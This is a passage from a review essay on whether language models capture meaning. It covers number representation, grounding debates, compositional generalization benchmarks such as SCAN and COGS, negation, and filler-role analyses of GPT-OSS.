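The studies of numbers reached different conclusions mainly because they tested different things. Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained probes on tasks such as finding the largest number in a list, and the probes did well on numerals such as *53*. Static vectors often did better than BERT's. None of the probes worked on numbers outside their training range, which suggests they had learned the order of particular numerals and not a general notion of size.

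When Johnson and colleagues (2020) tested models on spelled-out numbers and numbers above 100, the models could no longer compare values. Spelled-out numbers often have several parts, which a model has to combine before it can compare values. The models could usually tell that "two hundred three and fifty" is not a proper number. Naik and colleagues (2019) tested whether vectors capture which of two numbers is closer to a third. The vectors separated *three* from *one thousand* but not *three* from *four*, so a test with widely spaced numbers would give a better score than one with neighboring numbers. BERT also did poorly at filling in how many legs a bird has.

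These weaknesses did not stop later systems from doing mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. AI systems have since also solved open research problems. These results don't show how the newer models represent the size of a number.

### Reference and grounding

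A model can learn from text that *north* and *south* are opposites, but not which way to walk when someone says "go north". Pavlick left this problem, known as grounding, out of the review and called it a priority for future work. She noted that researchers had not yet done the same kind of semantic analysis on models trained on images as well as text.

The best-known objection comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). They define linguistic meaning as the relation between a form, such as the words on a page, and what the speaker intends to communicate. Because a language model's training data contain only forms, they argue that training on them "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", a passage Pavlick quotes in 2023. More text would not help, because it would still not include what speakers intend.

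Pavlick replied by treating communicative intent and contact with the world as separate requirements. She pointed out that people use symbols to calculate as well as to communicate. Someone who invents a private notation to solve a problem means something by it, even if they never plan to show it to anyone. If meaning comes from this kind of internal use, a model without communicative intent could still mean something by its symbols, depending on the form of the computations between its input and output.

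One of Pavlick's two replies on contact with the world is conceptual role semantics, the theory that a symbol gets its meaning mostly or entirely from its relations to other symbols, including the inferences it takes part in. For example, the phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" is meaningful now, although it doesn't yet refer to anyone. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) also defend this theory in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, and argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. Anyone who thinks that meaning requires reference will reject the theory, so this reply mostly shows that we don't have to accept Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

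The other reply accepts that words must refer and appeals to causal chains. The article's example is Jean Pavlick, the author's paternal grandmother. Most readers have never met her, but the name refers to her when they use it because they got it from someone who has. People learn about most things this way, and a model trained on human writing is at the end of the same chains. However, the example supports language models less than it seems to, because a reader who learns the name already knows some grandmothers in person, whereas a text-only model has no direct contact with anything.

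Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models could connect words to something outside ordinary text after seeing a few examples, much as a person who learns which way is north can work out south, east and west. For directions, they wrote small grids of zeros with a single 1, whose position showed the direction. A prompt might contain labeled grids for *north*, *east* and *northeast*, followed by a new grid whose correct label was *south*. For colors, they paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a color on a screen. The examples covered six basic colors and 57 shades from one region of the color space, and the test used colors from elsewhere.

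The models might have memorized RGB codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated each space. *Red* then had the wrong code, but its position relative to *blue* stayed the same. For spatial terms they swapped pairs such as *left* and *right*. A third version assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations. GPT-3's first answers were correct this often:

| Words not in the examples | True labels | Rotated or swapped | Random labels | Guessing within the category |
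|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colors | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |

When any of three answers could count, the scores with true labels rose to 64%, 60% and 34%. No GPT-2 model got more than 14% of its first answers right in any category. GPT-3's wrong answers for colors were fairly close. On average, its answers were 96 units from the right color in RGB space, compared with 175 for a random color name.

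*Representation in large language models* (2025) takes the similar scores for true and rotated colors as a sign that GPT-3 had learned the structure of color space. But a model could also score points by copying the name of the nearest example, which would work equally well after a rotation. Patel and Pavlick accepted part of a name, so *blue* counted as correct for *navy blue*, and *blue* was always among the examples. They report that requiring the exact name lowered the scores but left the same trends, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The compass results are less open to this objection because the examples did not include the answers.

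Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared models' vectors for color words with a color space based on human perception. They found a significant correspondence, which was stronger for warm colors. Pavlick also describes feeding the output of an image-processing network into a text-only language model through a simple linear map. The model produced roughly appropriate captions even when the image network had never received linguistic information, though it called a tennis racket a baseball bat.

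These results suggest that text preserves much of the structure of the world. They don't show that the model's words refer to anything before a researcher links them to the world, and the "world" in Patel and Pavlick's experiment was itself a string of digits.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad remains unconvinced. When he posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) accepts that people can learn new words from verbal descriptions, but argues that this depends on other words they learned through their senses and actions, which ChatGPT does not have. He denies that ChatGPT understands, and attributes its surprising success to regularities in language that become useful at a very large scale.

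Harnad's argument leaves open how many words need a direct connection. *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics* (Louwerse, 2026) examined one aspect of meaning, whether a word is positive or negative. Louwerse labeled a few words and gave every other word the label of its nearest labeled neighbor, using static vectors. In a set of 30 strongly emotional words, labeling two reduced the average uncertainty from 1 bit (a coin toss) to 0.674 bits. The effect was much weaker in a lexicon of 12,787 words, where text statistics added the most once about 15% of the words, or roughly 1,900, were labeled. A small grounded vocabulary may be enough to infer much about other words, but it would need more than two words.

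Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, defend the opposite view, that a model trained only on text can have internal states that refer to the world. They set two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, however indirectly, and training must have favored the state because it carries that information. Human writing provides the indirect link. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet the second condition, since an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is. One weakness of this argument is that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, which may be false.

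Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They don't claim that the models understand anything, so their view conflicts with Harnad's less than it first appears. Harnad thinks that understanding also involves a feeling of understanding, which their conditions don't address. The two sides do disagree about whether a connection that runs entirely through other people's words can be enough. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that it can, but acknowledge that depending completely on human intermediaries differs substantially from the biological case.

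## How models combine meanings

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) called this property systematicity. A symbolic system builds both sentences from the same words with the same rule, so if it can handle one, it can handle the other. The design of an ordinary neural network doesn't guarantee this, so a network could learn the first sentence and fail on the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded from this that such networks were not viable models of the mind, and that a network could behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.

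*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Some critics showed that specialized networks could be more systematic than the two had claimed, and others argued that people are less systematic than they had claimed. Pavlick reported a consensus that the sentence encodings of the time did not behave systematically, but she thought the experiments supported a weaker conclusion than they appeared to.

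### Small networks and invented languages

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested recurrent networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The networks had to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting.

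When Lake and Baroni held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of them correctly. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the new ones right. Accuracy fell when the held-out commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of commands that needed more right. Forcing it to produce the right number of actions raised this to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point was only part of the problem.

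In another experiment, the training set included "jump" only on its own, but "run", "walk" and "look" in every combination. The best network then got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right. With "turn left" in place of "jump", accuracy was 90.3%, probably because left turns also occur inside many other action sequences. The networks learned to combine "jump" with other words only gradually. With eight combinations in the training set, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Someone who had grasped the rule for "twice" wouldn't need 32 examples. Even the "turn left" network made strange mistakes, translating "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left".

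A good score on SCAN is not conclusive either. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse task, recovering the command from the actions.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used sentences closer to ordinary English. Their networks had to translate each sentence into a logical formula that identifies the participants' roles. The formula for "A cat smiled" states that there is a cat, x₁, and a smiling event, x₂, whose agent is x₁. The networks included a small transformer with 9.5 million parameters, and all of them started from random weights. On new sentences of familiar kinds, they scored between 96% and 99%. On sentences that required new combinations, the averages ranged from 16% to 35%, with the transformer at the top. Its average conceals large differences:

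| New in the test | Training example | Test example | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active verb in the passive | The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed | 99% |
| Object noun as subject | Henry liked a cockroach | The cockroach ate the bat | 87% |
| Subject noun as object | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog | 31% |
| Modifier on the subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned | 0% |
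| Deeper nesting | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced | 0% |

Pavlick's summary that transformers did "decently" on swaps between subject and object is fair for only one direction. The transformer could often put a known word into a familiar structure, but it could not build a new structure at all. Giving it 100 training sentences for each key word instead of one raised the overall average to 63%, but this was possible only for the cases with new words. A transformer with about five times as many parameters did no better.

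The zero scores still exaggerate how poorly the networks combine meanings. Kim and Linzen counted an answer as correct only if the whole formula matched exactly, and *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that incidental details of how the formulas are written greatly affect scores. A network may therefore fail partly because of the notation.

### Negation and phrases

Negation is a useful test because one short word reverses the meaning of a sentence. Pavlick describes a study in which Dasgupta and colleagues (2018) tested InferSent, the older model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is not more cheerful than the woman". They balanced the pairs so that a model relying on individual words would do no better than chance, which was 33%. InferSent was evidently using more than the individual words, but it scored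 only 50%.

More surprisingly, Kassner and Schütze (2020) and Ettinger (2020) found that pretrained models that correctly completed "birds can ___" with *fly* were just as likely to complete "birds cannot ___" the same way. Yet other tests suggested that models detect negation. BERT almost always preferred grammatical uses of *any*, which can follow *not* ("I don't have any") but can't appear in many positive sentences. Probes of several older models also identified whether *not* applied to a particular verb, with accuracy in the high 90s, although that test set had confounds. Both tasks concern grammar more than meaning, so a model can identify where *not* applies and still make the same prediction about birds.

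The evidence on short phrases was also mostly negative. Yu and Ettinger (2020, 2021) compared phrase similarity in BERT and related models with human similarity judgments. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen", for example, mean nearly the same thing but have no words in common. Once Yu and Ettinger controlled for shared words, the correlation was very low. In another study, a static model that gave each whole phrase its own vector was better than ELMo and BERT at judging whether a phrase's meaning comes from its parts, as in "application form", or not, as in "sitting duck". Shwartz and Dagan (2019) found that contextualized vectors were better than static ones at detecting that *carry* changes its meaning in "carry on", but performed poorly at identifying olive oil as oil made from olives.

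### What the tests can excuse

Pavlick gave two reasons for caution about experiments such as SCAN and COGS. The first is that human inference may not be systematic, since people's judgments about what follows from a sentence appear unsystematic even when researchers control the sentences carefully. Tests with a perfectly regular link between grammar and meaning may therefore poorly predict how a model will handle real language. In Ettinger's study, models did poorly on template sentences such as "A robin is not a tree" but much better on negated sentences based on real text.

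Human inconsistency excuses some of the failures on nesting, because COGS includes sentences with up to 12 levels and people have trouble with far fewer. But Kim and Linzen looked separately at sentences with three to five levels, which people can understand, and no type of network averaged above 3% accuracy. Human inconsistency doesn't excuse the errors with *hedgehog* either, since children as young as 20 months can use a noun as an object after hearing it only as a subject.

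The second reason is that these networks learned an artificial task from scratch. People meet a new word after years of exposure to language, and pretraining also changes how a network generalizes. This reason is stronger than the first because it applies to every result from SCAN and COGS. It doesn't apply to the "birds cannot fly" result, which came from pretrained models, or to the phrase studies, which used pretrained models and ordinary English. The phrase studies are less famous than SCAN but are better evidence for Pavlick's negative verdict on the models of the time.

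### A smaller gap

The 2025 article on symbols, whose five co-authors include Pavlick and Lake, is considerably more positive. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between people and neural networks in compositionality, but describe it as "smaller than ever before". They note that large language models can combine ideas unlikely to have appeared together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They also cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training set.

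Some of this evidence is anecdotal, as the article acknowledges, and it involves several different abilities. Writing a proof in verse combines a style with a topic, and a model could do that well and still make mistakes about who did what to whom. Using new grammatical structures is closer to what COGS tests, but producing a structure is different from interpreting it correctly.

Experiments with meta-learning provide more direct evidence. Researchers train a network on many small learning problems rather than one fixed task. Each problem has its own examples and test, so the network can practice interpreting familiar words in new combinations. Lake and Baroni used this method in 2023 to get human-like generalization from a small, standard network. By contrast, newer architectures trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalize systematically. These results support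 Pavlick's second reason for caution, since what a network has learned beforehand seems to matter a great deal.

Pavlick reported that earlier language models sometimes changed their answers when *film* replaced *movie*. According to Griffiths and colleagues, changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can still lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Irrelevant influences affect people too. Like language models, they let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid.

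### Fillers and roles

Better behavior does not reveal how a model combines meanings. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed that networks store a sentence as a set of fillers bound to roles. In "cats chase dogs", *cats* fills the subject role, *chase* the verb role and *dogs* the object role. Adding the word vectors would lose this information, so the proposal first combines each filler's vector with its role's vector using the tensor product (⊗), which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid.

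Suppose *cats* is (1, 2), *dogs* is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the calculation is as follows:

- *cats* ⊗ subject has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0).
- *dogs* ⊗ object has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1).
- Their sum has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1).

If the dogs chase the cats, the sum has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) instead. The two sentences now have different representations, although they use the same word vectors. With these simple roles, the subject can be read from the first column and the object from the second. A real network would not be so tidy, so the full formula includes a further step:

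E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here each fᵢ is a filler and rᵢ is its role. Σ adds the grids together, W stretches and rotates the sum, and b shifts the result to give the final vector, E.

To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues chose a set of possible roles and fitted the formula to a network's vectors. They then replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. The formula is restrictive enough to fail this test, whereas an overly flexible map can align a network with almost any algorithm. For small networks that reversed lists of letters, the formula worked almost perfectly when the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends. It worked badly when the roles recorded only the position from the left or were the same for every letter.

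The main experiment tested GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and rewriting sentences as passives, as questions or in the present tense. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input at every layer, but not those for the instructions. The best set of roles was specific to the task, and each token's vector stored the token and everything before it. With these roles, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own.

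The researchers, however, supplied the roles by writing a procedure for each task that labeled every token with its position, such as the adjective describing the subject. The formula therefore started from a grammatical analysis that GPT-OSS has to compute. McCoy and colleagues say they are describing the structure of the vectors, not how the network produces them.

They also intervened causally by editing part of the representation. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for *polite* as an adjective of the object and added its vector for *polite* as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense-changing task, moving adjectives this way worked 98% of the time. Mean accuracy across 31 types of edit was 0.903. To move a word to a new role, the researchers usually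 had to edit the vectors of other tokens too, which suggests that sentence structure is spread across the input. In a separate check, edits that followed grammatical structure worked well, but edits that followed only word order did not.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether fillers and roles are separate parts of the code or whether each pair has an unrelated vector of its own. They withheld some pairs while fitting the formula, for example by leaving out every sentence with *scientist* as the subject. The formula could still supply suitable vectors for the missing pairs. It clearly beat the best strategy available without systematic binding in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all except arithmetic.

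However, this does not show that GPT-OSS can understand a word in a role the word never had in training. The researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, and *scientist* had presumably appeared as a subject many times in GPT-OSS's training data. Kim and Linzen had withheld *hedgehog* as an object from the network's training data. The two results are compatible if a network learns an orderly code only for the combinations in its training data, which McCoy and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation.

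The code also varies within a model. McCoy and colleagues examined the vectors for sentence-ending full stops in seven language models, including GPT-OSS. A separate network could often reconstruct the whole sentence from the full stop's vector. For complex sentences, roles based on linear position consistently fitted these vectors much better than roles based on grammar. This may help explain why Denning and colleagues found the vector for "The lawyer saved the author" closer to that of its reversal, "The author saved the lawyer", than to that of its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer". Both put the author first and the lawyer last, so a code based on position would not bring the passive closer to the original for having the same meaning.

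### An existing theory or a new one?

Pavlick's main open question was what a computational model of semantics should accomplish. A model might implement a theory that linguists already have, or its behavior might lead them to a new one. She thought both aims were worthwhile but that researchers should choose one for each study, because the two aims require different evidence.

To show that a network implements an existing theory, researchers have to state the theory clearly in advance, then look for its parts in the network. Training can bring a network close to such a theory. McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, describes a network trained on many artificial languages consistent with a theory of syllable structure. It could then learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. It did not follow the theory exactly, because it could also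 learn languages that the theory rules out, though it needed far more examples to do so. McCoy leaves open whether existing language models implement any theory of this kind.

The GPT-OSS experiments come closer to an answer, because the researchers specified the fillers and roles in advance and showed that editing them changes the output. McCoy and colleagues still reject the conclusion that GPT-OSS simply implements a symbol system. They favor limitivism, an intermediate view that networks approximate symbol systems without matching them exactly. As evidence, they report that the separate network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors at full stops, but 96% from the formula's imitations of those vectors, even though it had trained only on the real ones. The formula seems to produce a cleaner version of a structure that GPT-OSS implements imperfectly.

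However, a structure of fillers and roles records only that *red* describes *boat*, much as a sentence diagram does, and not what "red boat" means. To show that a network implements formal semantics, researchers would need to find both the operation that applies *red* to *boat* and its result. The GPT-OSS experiments do not address Yu and Ettinger's question of whether a model gives "average person" a meaning close to that of "ordinary citizen".

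To support the other option, researchers have to turn a model's behavior into an explicit theory, derive predictions from it and test them on people. Good performance by the model would not be enough. Griffiths and colleagues report some progress on tasks that involve learning and combining rules, where networks trained by meta-learning matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did. They suggest that symbolic theories may describe the problem that people and networks solve, while neural networks describe how both approximately solve it. If so, linguists could keep much of an existing theory and still need a new one for the mental process.

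Boleda (2025) takes a third view in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, arguing that language is partly discrete and partly graded, and that neural networks can handle both. For instance, the choice between *is* and *are* is usually all-or-nothing, while the difference between *fast* and *swift* is hard to define. Many units in a network likewise give graded outputs for some inputs and nearly on-or-off outputs for others.

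Most of Pavlick's evidence comes from grammar. In one older translation system, changing a single neuron switched a French verb from past to present tense. In GPT-2, researchers found a circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ___" by detecting the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other one. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that GPT-2 reuses some of the circuit's components for another task, but Griffiths and colleagues note that small changes in syntax can break the circuit as a whole.

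Boleda has much less evidence about the meanings of whole sentences. Her examples are an attention head in BERT that links pronouns to the words they refer to and a neuron in GPT-2 that responds to negation. Older models could already detect *not*, and the neuron doesn't show that GPT-2 draws the right conclusion from it. She also admits that her definition of near-discrete processing is fuzzy. This makes the synthesis hard to refute, because both rule-like and graded results would fit it. To become a theory of semantics, it would have to predict which parts of meaning a model handles in each way, and whether people handle the same parts in the same way.
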